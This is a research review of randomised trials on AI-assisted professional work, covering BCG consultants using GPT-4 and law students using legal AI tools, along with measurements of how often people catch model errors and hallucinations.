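The participants were 758 consultants, about 7% of BCG's staff below management level, most of them early in their careers. They volunteered, and BCG counted honest effort towards their annual bonus. It also told supervisors about the top 20% of performers and withheld the bonus credit from the bottom 5%, but it gave no extra reward for speed.

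The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to work on launching a new product and 373 to work on a strategy case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well. A platform built for the experiment recorded every request and reply.

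Senior BCG staff who had once done the participants' job designed the tasks. The researchers tested the tasks on GPT-4 and adjusted them over several rounds. For the product arm, they confirmed that GPT-4 gave useful, high-quality answers to simple requests. For the strategy arm, they wanted a case that consultants would usually solve but that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions. Mollick wrote that such a case was hard to find because GPT-4 was already surprisingly capable.

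### Eighteen tasks that suited GPT-4

In the product arm, the consultants had 90 minutes to take a new shoe from first idea to launch in 18 steps. They proposed ideas for neglected markets, divided customers into segments, wrote slogans and a press release, and drafted a memo to inspire employees. An executive at a large footwear company said the steps closely matched the real process there. MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10, with three graders for each answer.

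| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 130 | 129 | 126 |
| Average quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes taken to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |

On average, consultants completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster, and quality rose by about 32%. The 2023 working paper reported a 40% quality gain, a figure that still appears in accounts of the study.

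The size of the gain depends on the grader. When GPT-4 graded the answers, it gave even the unaided consultants an average of 7.1, and the gain shrank to between 17% and 19%. Design students with experience in footwear, who graded all 18 steps, found gains of 36% and 39%. When design students rated only the originality of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 12% and 14%. GPT-4 helped under every grader, but the 32% figure is specific to one set of graders and one scoring guide.

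Weaker consultants seemed to benefit more. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. Part of that difference probably comes from grouping consultants by their baseline scores. Some were in the lower half because they did worse than usual on that task, and they would tend to do better on the next one with or without AI.

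### A brand case that GPT-4 got wrong

In the strategy arm, the consultants advised the chief executive of a fictional clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. They received a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a memo recommending which brand the company should invest in to increase its revenue.

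The spreadsheet looked complete, but anyone who relied on it alone would choose the wrong brand, because the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but did not account for the significance of those details, so it reached a wrong conclusion even when it had all the materials.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
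| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Number who were wrong | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Average minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Average coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The share of correct recommendations was 84.5% in the group without GPT-4 and about 65% across the two groups with it, a difference of 19 percentage points. The paper's abstract understates this as "19% less likely", because the share was 23% lower in relative terms.

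Consultants using GPT-4 wrote their memos faster, and the memos read better. BCG consultants outside the experiment and business school students graded coherence, judging how clear, persuasive and well argued each memo was without being told which brand was correct. The coherence scores and times in the table cover all memos, right and wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report coherence separately for the wrong memos, but not times. Among the 105 consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.33 for coherence. After adjusting for differences between consultants, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 added 1.78 points, or 1.45 with the overview.

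Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored an estimated 7 or so, while correct memos written without it averaged 5.95. The estimates for wrong memos are imprecise because only 20 of the consultants who wrote them had worked without AI. A partner at the firm who judged the memos by how well they argued their case would still have tended to prefer the wrong ones written with GPT-4.

The overview of prompting appears to have made consultants less accurate. Those who received it were right about 11 percentage points less often than those who had only GPT-4, and they finished sooner. The gap in correctness is significant only at the 10% level, so it may be partly chance. The overview may also have made people more willing to hand the whole case to GPT-4, but the experiment did not test this. In the product arm, the same overview raised quality slightly.

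To explain the fall, Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Participants could have ignored GPT-4 and worked as the control group did, but 97.6% of those with access, across both arms, used it at least once.

GPT-4 saved the average consultant about 9 minutes on the brand case but raised the error rate by 19 percentage points. Leaving aside the better writing, the time saved makes up for the extra errors only if a wrong recommendation does the firm less harm than losing about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. A wrong recommendation on where a company should invest surely does far more harm.

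The experiment also gives a rough idea of the detection rate. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to everyone who asked, about 65% of the consultants with access avoided its error. Some of them probably never asked it which brand to choose and would have been right about as often as the control group. The detection rate among those who did ask was therefore probably below 65%, compared with the roughly 79% needed for the court brief in the earlier example.

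### One task, chosen to fail

Because access to GPT-4 was assigned at random, the differences between the groups are very likely due to GPT-4 and not to who chooses to use it. The brand case therefore shows that using a model for the wrong task can worsen results, even when the people using it are able, motivated and working in their own field.

The experiment does not show how often AI help harms consultants' work. The researchers picked the brand case because consultants could solve it and GPT-4 could not, which makes the harm as large as possible. The result would have been the same whether one in three of a consultant's tasks resembled that case or one in three hundred. The 18 product steps have the opposite problem, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 did well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that having a single task outside the frontier is a limitation. Their preregistered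 plan did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

The experiment also did not require consultants to sort tasks as a firm does. Each consultant worked in one arm, on tasks that were all on the same side of the frontier, so the study cannot show how well people would divide a week of mixed work between themselves and the model. It shows, more narrowly, that many consultants did not recognise this case as one to keep from the model.

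The two arms also measured different things. The product steps had no right answers, so graders scored creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness. Correctness was the main measure only for the brand case. If the researchers had scored the brand memos only for coherence, they would have recorded a gain of 18% to 25% there too and missed that the recommendations had got worse. A firm that tests a model by asking managers whether the drafts look good could miss the same problem. The product arm's gain is real for slogans and ideas, whose quality depends mostly on how readers respond, but it is much weaker evidence that the facts in a market analysis were true.

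Other features of the experiment limit how widely its results apply. The participants were junior consultants whose employer rewarded quality and ignored speed. People paid by the number of jobs they finish might rely on the model more heavily. Experience probably matters too. Consultants in their first year at BCG were about 12 percentage points less likely to get the brand case right than longer-serving colleagues with the same access to GPT-4.

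### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Consultants used GPT-4 in very different ways, which average results don't show. In 2023, Mollick described two approaches that seemed to work. "Centaurs" did some parts of the work themselves and gave others to the model. "Cyborgs" worked with the model throughout, passing sentences and ideas back and forth.

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) later analyzed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and the 244 consultants who had it for the brand case. Their paper, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, adds a third group to the earlier cyborgs and centaurs. Cyborgs, 60% of the consultants, decided what needed doing but let GPT-4 shape much of how they did it. Centaurs, 14% or about 34 people, kept control of both. "Self-automators", the remaining 27%, gave the model the data and instructions, often in a single request, and accepted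 what it returned.

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. It also reports that 44% of the self-automators, about 29 people or one in eight of those with access to GPT-4, changed nothing in the model's output. They had the model write a strategy memo for a chief executive and didn't check it, knowing that their employer would assess the result.

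Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. The published summaries don't give each group's accuracy, but it can be estimated from the overall results. About 159 of the 244 consultants, or 65%, chose correctly. Since centaurs did best, the other 210 were right at most about 65% of the time, and at least about 60% even if all 34 centaurs were right. Cyborgs and self-automators together were therefore about 20 points less accurate than consultants without AI.

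This undermines the early advice that either approach would work. Cyborgs worked hard, and some asked GPT-4 to check its own answer, but it sometimes persuaded them by confidently defending the wrong brand.

Telling staff to work as centaurs, which is roughly what Candelon and colleagues recommend for high-stakes decisions, might not raise accuracy, because the consultants in the experiment chose their own style. Those who were confident in their analysis may have been more inclined to do it themselves, and they might have got the case right with any tool or none. Separating the effect of the style from that of the person would require assigning styles at random. The summaries also don't show whether centaurs beat the control group's 84.5% accuracy, which a firm would need to know when deciding whether to allow a model on such cases.

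The centaur pattern suggests that some tasks are too large to sort as a single unit. GPT-4 did parts of the brand memo well, such as explaining a formula or tidying prose, but got a judgement wrong. A firm that banned the model from strategy memos would avoid such errors but lose the useful help, while a firm that allowed it without restriction would get both.

The researchers also concluded that centaurs deepened their knowledge of business analysis, cyborgs learned how to work with AI, and self-automators learned neither. A single exercise of under an hour is weak evidence of lasting skill, though the pattern is plausible.

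Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, thinks self-automators are more common in ordinary offices than in the study, where people knew researchers were watching. In Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, she warns against automating a recommendation to a chief executive, but says automation seems fine for repetitive, low-risk work. Katherine Kellogg of MIT, another of the researchers, suggests letting new employees experiment with the model during their first weeks and giving them feedback on the results.

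### The GenAI wall

The BCG consultants were working in their own field, but firms also hope that a model will let people do somebody else's job. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a British company that runs an online derivatives trading platform. The experiment tested when AI lets outsiders to an occupation match the people who do the work every day.

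The work was writing articles on investing for IG's website. Web analysts normally do this. The researchers compared 12 of them with 26 marketing specialists, whose jobs are related, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose jobs are not. Everyone first planned an article, with its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. Chance decided who could use generative AI tools that IG had built for its staff. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades out of 5, with the two groups of outsiders using AI:

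| Group | People in the study | Plan | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

Without AI, the web analysts planned better articles than both other groups. With it, the differences in planning were too small to detect. AI brought the marketing specialists level with the web analysts in writing, but the technology specialists stayed about 13% behind. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI can no longer close such a gap the "GenAI wall". With AI, planning took 23 minutes on average instead of 63, and writing took 22 instead of 87.

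Interviews suggested why the technology specialists fell short. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that these specialists treated articles like technical documentation. They cut phrases that looked like marketing spin, removed lines inviting readers to act, and shortened articles below the length that works best for search engines. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. The marketing specialists had the same tools but could tell which parts of a draft were worth keeping.

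The earlier cost formulas for checked delegation leave out this problem. They assume that a reviewer either catches an error or misses it, but a reviewer who doesn't know the field can also damage a good draft. The firm then pays for a check that lowers quality. The published accounts give no grades for the tool's unedited drafts, so it is unclear whether the technology specialists would have scored higher by changing nothing.

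Candelon and Bojinov place the writing task outside the jagged frontier. As the BCG paper uses the term, that would mean AI made people's articles worse. The published scores show only that technology specialists with AI did worse than web analysts, and the specialists may still have written better articles with AI than without it. The same tool on the same task closed the gap with web analysts for one group of staff but not for another, so a firm has to specify who checks the work as well as which tasks the model does.

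The experiment was small, with only 12 web analysts, some of whom had no AI, so finding no difference between them and the marketing specialists is weak evidence that the two groups were equal. The graders scored clarity and writing competence, and the accounts describe no separate check for factual mistakes. For a company that sells derivatives, a false statement about an investment could cost far more than a dull article would.

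### Work the model could not do alone

In a later trial at BCG, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked consultants to do data science tasks that were outside the consultants' own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). According to BCG, the tasks covered coding, statistical understanding and predictive modelling. One group was trained to use a business version of ChatGPT that could run data analysis. The control group was trained to use traditional resources, such as the programming forum Stack Overflow, and BCG asked it not to use generative AI. BCG's own data scientists did the same tasks as a benchmark.

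The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as the data scientists. The manuscript reports 573 participants, while *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (Neely, 2026) gives 487 for the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

Comparing this trial with the brand case shows why a firm shouldn't simply reserve for people every task that the model fails alone. GPT-4 could not do either task unaided, yet its help lowered consultants' results on the brand case and raised them in data science. A likely reason is that the consultants were already good at brand cases and had little to gain, but started from a low level in data science. Errors may also have been easier to notice in data science, because failing code often produces an error message, while a wrong choice of brand looks just like a right one. The trials did not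 test either explanation.

The gains disappeared when the consultants no longer had ChatGPT. Those who had used it then answered technical questions no better than those who had not. A firm could therefore get useful data analysis from consultants who use ChatGPT, but it would still need data scientists to check a model's analysis.

### What newer models might change

The BCG trials used GPT-4, and the researchers designed the IG experiment in 2024. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the brand case with a model from 2025 or 2026. A current model would probably notice the clue in the interview notes, which would move the case inside the frontier. A firm that had barred AI from strategy cases because of the 2023 results would then be giving up a benefit for an outdated reason. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote that any given task may move inside the frontier when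 a new model comes out.

But if GPT-4's successors solved the brand case, a rerun with them would show little about how people react when the models are wrong. Consultants in 2026 might be more alert to errors than those in 2023, who had known ChatGPT for about six months, or less alert because the models are right more often. To find out, researchers would need a new case that current models get wrong and consultants usually get right, and such cases were already hard to find with GPT-4.

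## Experiments with lawyers

Legal work should be easier to grade than consulting, because a lawyer's claims usually rest on a text that a grader can look up, such as a statute, a judgment or a contract clause. Since 2023 researchers have run several randomised trials on legal work, and in some they counted the model's fabrications as well as grading the finished documents. Almost all the participants were law students, so the results apply most directly to junior lawyers' work.

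### Large savings in time, small changes in grades

The earliest of these trials, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz 2024), took place at the University of Minnesota Law School in the summer of 2023. Fifty-nine students and recent graduates completed four assignments. They drafted a federal complaint, a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a page of an employee handbook on breaks for expressing breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product. Only the handbook page required them to find the law themselves.

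Each participant used GPT-4 for two assignments and worked without AI on the other two. They first watched about two hours of training videos, which advised them to think an assignment through before using the model. The researchers paid participants a flat $300 and told them to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervising lawyer, because the imaginary client wanted to limit fees. Participants timed themselves. For each assignment, one researcher graded all the answers on a four-point scale without knowing who had used GPT-4.

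| Assignment | Grade without AI | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without AI | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Handbook page | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

The time savings on all four tasks were statistically significant. Only the contract's grade rose by a statistically significant amount, about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+. On the contract and the complaint, GPT-4 helped the weaker students most, while time savings were about the same for slow and fast workers.

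The client memo was the assignment most like BCG's brand case, since it required a judgement based on a handful of sources. GPT-4 saved the least time on it, and the average grade fell slightly. With so few students, the true effect could be anywhere between a fall of 0.34 (a full step, as from a B to a B−) and a rise of 0.18. Choi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 speeds up legal work without degrading it, but the evidence for this is weaker for the memo than for the other three assignments.

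Before they knew their grades, the participants rated how helpful GPT-4 had been on each assignment. Their ratings followed the same order as both the grade gains and the percentage time savings, with the contract first and the memo last. Choi and colleagues infer that lawyers could pick out the tasks where the model helps. But the participants may simply have rated how much time GPT-4 saved them, which a person can notice without knowing whether the analysis is right.

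### A legal database against a reasoning model

GPT-4 relied mostly on its training data. By 2024 lawyers could buy tools that searched legal databases before answering, and OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared o1-preview, Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool from the legal publisher vLex, and no AI on six assignments done by upper-level law students. According to the paper, two law firms and two law schools funded the trial, while OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products but no funding.

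In the journal version, both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. The 2025 working paper had slightly different productivity figures. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives a fuller set of its results, from 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan:

| Working paper, 2025 | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
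|---|---|---|
| Assignments with better quality | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Quality gain in those assignments | 8% to 15% | about 10% to 28% |
| Assignments finished faster | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Time saved | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Productivity gain | about 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 |

If productivity means quality per hour, the top figures look high. Together, o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving give about 78% more quality per hour, well short of 140%. Averaging each student's ratio could explain the gap, because a few very fast students would pull the average up. A firm estimating the hours a tool will save should use the time figures.

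The gains differed a lot by assignment. Productivity rose most on persuasive letters and on analysing a complaint. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional assignment, whereas in the GPT-4 trial a contract had been the one assignment with a clear quality gain. The two trials used different tools and different contracts, so they don't contradict each other, but neither trial alone is enough evidence for a firm to put "contract drafting" on a list of approved tasks.

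Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Only o1-preview made the legal analysis deeper, and it did so in three of the six assignments. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that students with o1-preview were more accurate when analysing a single document supplied with the assignment.

That exception helps to explain the difference in hallucinations. Because Vincent AI draws its answers from a legal database, its citations usually come from documents that exist, and students can open them. According to the working paper, also titled *AI-Powered Lawyering*, people using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as people using no AI. o1-preview used its extra computation on the argument and had no legal database. Better reasoning was enough when the assignment supplied the text, but the model had to recall any outside authorities,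 and a fuller argument probably needed more of them.

The trial can't confirm this explanation because the two products differed in more than their method. Vincent AI also gave its users ready-made prompts, which may have kept students closer to the sources. The counts are small, but the difference between 11 and 3 is in the direction one would expect from how the tools work.

### What retrieval leaves in

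LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations for its research tool, and other providers made similar claims. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that the retrieval-based tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did.

Their rate looks very different from the three hallucinations in the Vincent AI condition because they tested other tools and judged the raw answers, whereas Schwarcz and colleagues judged work that students had read and edited. They also counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, a much wider category than invented cases.

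Retrieval is least able to remove errors in which an answer cites a real source for something the source doesn't support. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender described asking the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis about points such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not contain what the tool attributed to it. Because the tool misread a real case, checking that the case exists won't expose the error. The reviewer has to read each cited case to see whether it supports the point, which can take as long as the research would have.

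### Finding facts in a case file

Some tools shorten that reading by showing the user the exact passage. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which law students read legal complaints with AI help. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), AI highlighting in the complaint cut the 206 students' time by 30% with no measured drop in quality. AI summaries saved no time and brought no other improvement. A plausible reason is that readers of a highlighted complaint are already looking at the source, while readers of a summary must go back to the complaint before relying on it.

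Worledge and colleagues built their own tool on the same principle for a court. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. When the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% should have led to a smaller award.

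Their assistant searches the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and has GPT-4.1 pick out the quotations and tables relevant to each requirement. Ordinary software then looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends whether the requirement is satisfied, with links to the remaining extracts. This check should keep all invented quotations from reaching the user, though the model can still misread a real one.

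The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case. Three trained annotators had labelled every case beforehand, and the majority view counted as the right answer.

| What the student had to decide | Correct without AI | Correct with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the last payment date proven, and was the claim in time? | 78% | 88% | 34% |
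| Is the balance at the time of write-off proven? | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Is the debtor's last known address proven? | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Is every later owner of the debt documented? | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Is there evidence that the defendant agreed to the debt? | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Is there a valid sworn declaration? | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Does the request stay within the original complaint? | 90% | 91% | 24% |

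On average, students with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often, so they made nearly half as many errors, and they took about a quarter less time per requirement. The accuracy gains can be distinguished from chance only in the first three rows, where the answer depends on a particular fact somewhere in a long file. Finding such a fact is slow, but confirming one that the software has highlighted takes seconds, so V is tiny compared with C in the cost formula.

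The evidence that the assistant prevents the most serious errors is weaker. Eleven reviews in each group concerned a case with a defect that should have prevented any judgment. Students without the assistant rejected eight of these, and students with it rejected nine. Both groups missed half of the six cases in which ownership of the debt was not properly documented. The assistant helped more with errors in the amount claimed, where students caught 17 of 18 instead of 11. It also prevented many wrongful rejections of sound cases. An average accuracy score weighs wrongful rejections and missed defects equally, although a wrongful rejection delays the creditor and a missed defect can cost the defendant part of their wages for an unproven debt.

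The court's staff also have much less time per case and much more experience than the students did. Worledge and colleagues expect that the assistant might help hurried staff reject more defective cases than it helped the students reject, but they have not yet tested this.

### Taking the model away

The trials so far measured work done with access to the model, but lawyers also have to explain their work to clients and judges without the model's help. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota tested whether early help from AI leaves people with a poorer grasp of the material.

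About 100 second- and third-year students did four tasks on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it is sold. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the design:

| Task | Time limit | Group with early AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesise the legal rule from five supplied sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
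| Answer six multiple-choice questions, without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's situation in a memo | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview, Schwarcz said the researchers told the early-AI group to upload the sources and ask for a synthesis, then read the sources, check the model's answer against them and ask follow-up questions.

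Students who used AI for the synthesis worked faster, and their memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that this advantage would reverse once students stopped using AI, but the early-AI group also wrote better application memos when neither group used it. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each student's performance on the synthesis, so Schwarcz attributes it to a better understanding of the rule.

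Another explanation is that the early-AI group had better notes, since students could consult their own synthesis memos while they wrote the application memo. That would also produce an advantage that disappears after adjusting for the quality of the synthesis. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of understanding because students answered them without notes or sources, and on those the reported finding is only that early AI use did no harm. For a firm, the lesson is the same either way, since an associate who gets a good summary of the law and checks it can go on to use it. Whether the associate has also learned more is less certain, and a three-hour experiment can't show how years of such work would affect a lawyer's skills.

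The revision task went worse. Students with weak memos improved them with Gemini, but those with strong memos often made theirs slightly worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that blurred their meaning. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports his advice to limit AI use under tight deadlines.

Part of that pattern may come from luck in the first grades rather than from AI, as with the BCG consultants grouped by their baseline scores. All the students revised with Gemini, so there is no comparison group that revised for 20 minutes without it. The deterioration is plausible, because a model can worsen a careful paragraph more than it can improve it, but the trial is weaker evidence for the deterioration than for the gain in synthesis.

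### Practising lawyers

There is much less evidence from qualified lawyers. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal aid workers up to two months of access to paid AI tools. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, these included GPT-4, the legal assistant CoCounsel and Gavel, which automates documents. By the end, 90% reported being more productive, but only a quarter put the increase at medium to high.

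Chien and Kim gave everyone in their pilot the AI tools and randomised only the support. Of the people who got office hours, examples from colleagues and individual help, 88% reported a positive effect, compared with 62% of those who got only access to the tools. The pilot had no comparison group without AI, and nobody measured the quality of the work or counted errors.

The pilot is more useful as a record of how practitioners sort tasks when left to choose for themselves. They mainly used AI for document summaries, preliminary research or research to confirm what they already thought, first drafts, and translation, including from legal language into plain English. They still worried about errors, so they chose work that a lawyer would check before anyone relied on it. Summaries are a doubtful choice because omissions are hard to notice.

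Training may also help students. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, ran a randomized experiment in which 164 law students took an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. A ten-minute training session led students to use the model more and improved their grades. At BCG, by contrast, the overview of prompting seems to have made consultants less accurate on the brand case. Training that mainly encourages people to use a model will help on tasks the model does well and hurt on the others, so a firm should pair it with guidance on which tasks suit the model.

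Worledge and colleagues mention one other test with practitioners, in which four lawyers specialising in software used a model trained to check dataset licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not quantify the change in accuracy. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of generative AI inside a law firm. Such a trial would involve confidential files, and partners may not want to withhold a tool from a random half of their associates. A firm could still run a small trial by having two associates do the same research on a closed matter, one with the tool and one without.

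### What the grades leave out

J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers who compared Vincent AI with o1-preview, told Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool." That is a fair summary of the grades. But work done with o1-preview showed larger quality gains than work done with Vincent AI while containing nearly four times as many hallucinations. A marker can deduct points for a false citation and still give a higher total because the structure is clearer and the argument deeper, but a court doesn't offset errors in that way.

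If the 127 students did all six assignments and a third of the work fell to each condition, each tool was used for about 254 pieces of work. Eleven hallucinations would then be about 4.3 per hundred pieces, and three would be about 1.2, close to the rate without AI. The earlier court-brief example gives a rough idea of the cost. There, a lawyer's draft costs 2,000, and an error that reaches the court costs 50,000. The largest time saving with o1-preview, 28%, is worth 560 per brief, but the extra hallucinations, about 3 per hundred, would cost an average of about 1,575. Using o1-preview would therefore lose money on a brief, but it would save money on any document where a hallucination cost less than about 17,800.

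This calculation probably overstates the loss because it assumes that each hallucination was in a different document and would have done the full damage. It also assumes that only the student checked the work. If a supervising lawyer reads juniors' drafts anyway and catches nine errors in ten, the average loss falls to about 160 and using o1-preview is again worthwhile. The value of a faster and more eloquent draft therefore depends on the share of errors that supervisors catch, which none of these trials measured.

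Scoring accuracy separately helps only in part. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law and compared them with a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the score, and the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer made up the rest. A wrong answer that was clear and cited respectable sources could therefore still receive a good part of the marks. A firm that uses such scores to sort its tasks needs to know how often the answers were seriously wrong, which can't be seen from an average.

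The trials tested older AI models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and o1-preview and the tested version of Vincent AI from 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in these trials, had been succeeded by Gemini 3 when Bednar and his colleagues published. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a strong model. Law professors who compared its answers with their colleagues' without knowing which was which preferred Gemini's about 76% of the time (Salinas, 2026). Vendors have also begun to combine retrieval with reasoning models, so a lawyer in 2026 may no longer have to choose between Vincent AI's sources and o1-preview's analysis. The hallucination counts are therefore probably too high for current tools. The findings about people, such as the doubtful late revisions, should hold for longer, though they too may change as lawyers get used to better models.

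### Which legal tasks gained safely

The safest gains came in tasks where the lawyer already had all the sources and the tool pointed to the relevant passage. The clearest example is checking a debt file for a date or a balance, which students did faster and more accurately with AI. Analysing a supplied complaint with o1-preview is another. Synthesising a rule from five supplied sources is also in this group, provided the lawyer reads the sources, as the students were told to. Drafting a simple contract from agreed terms looks fairly safe too, though the evidence that AI improves the contract is inconsistent.

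Tasks that required legal authorities from outside the file sped up just as much, but their safety depended on the tool. When a lawyer drafts a persuasive letter with a model that doesn't look up cases, every citation needs checking. A retrieval-based tool eliminates most invented cases, so the checker should focus on whether the real ones support the argument.

The case for delegation was weakest for advice that rests on judgement. GPT-4 cut the time spent on the client memo by 12% and may have lowered its quality. Letting a model rework a strong memo shortly before a deadline also seems a poor use of it, since the possible improvement is small and the lawyer has little time to notice a change in meaning. Using models to search for rare defects remains unproven, and one extra catch in eleven is too little evidence for a court or firm to reduce the time people spend looking for them.

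## Whether professionals catch the model's errors

Many firms tell their staff to use a model but check its work. How well that rule works depends on the share of errors the staff catch. In the earlier court-brief example, checking the model's draft was cheaper than having a lawyer write the brief only if reviewers caught at least about 79% of the model's errors. In most of the experiments that allow an estimate, people caught far fewer, though the tasks and kinds of error varied widely.

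### Highlighting the doubtful passages

The most direct measurement comes from an experiment at the consultancy Accenture, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Researchers from MIT and Accenture asked the firm's research professionals to write executive summaries of two company profiles. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, gives the number of participants as 140. They all received ChatGPT's output and the prompts behind it, could use as much of the text as they liked, could look up any source, and had 70 hours to finish.

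The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the text. The first had no highlighting. The second marked statements that might be untrue in orange and had a list in blue below the text of prompt material that ChatGPT had left out. The third had the same marks and list, and also marked passages that matched the prompt and trusted sources in purple.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions marked | Errors, omissions and confirmed text marked |
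|---|---|---|---|
| Share of omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Time compared with no highlighting | – | No significant difference | 43% longer on the first summary, 61% on the second |

Without highlighting, these professionals missed about five out of six omissions. Highlighting had a smaller effect on errors in general. The group without it missed 31% more errors than the others on the first summary and 10% more on the second. This smaller effect is to be expected, since omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

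Marking the confirmed passages took a lot of time and did not help people find more omissions, so the version that marked only errors and omissions looks like the better design. But with fewer than 50 people in each group, a moderate slowdown from the extra checking could have gone undetected.

The tool was hypothetical, so its highlighting came from a mixture of software and human judgement. A real tool would miss some omissions and flag some text that was fine, so 54% is probably optimistic. The figure is still surprisingly low, given that the researchers listed omissions under the text. Some participants may have seen a listed item and decided it didn't matter. The researchers also left some planted errors unmarked to test attention.

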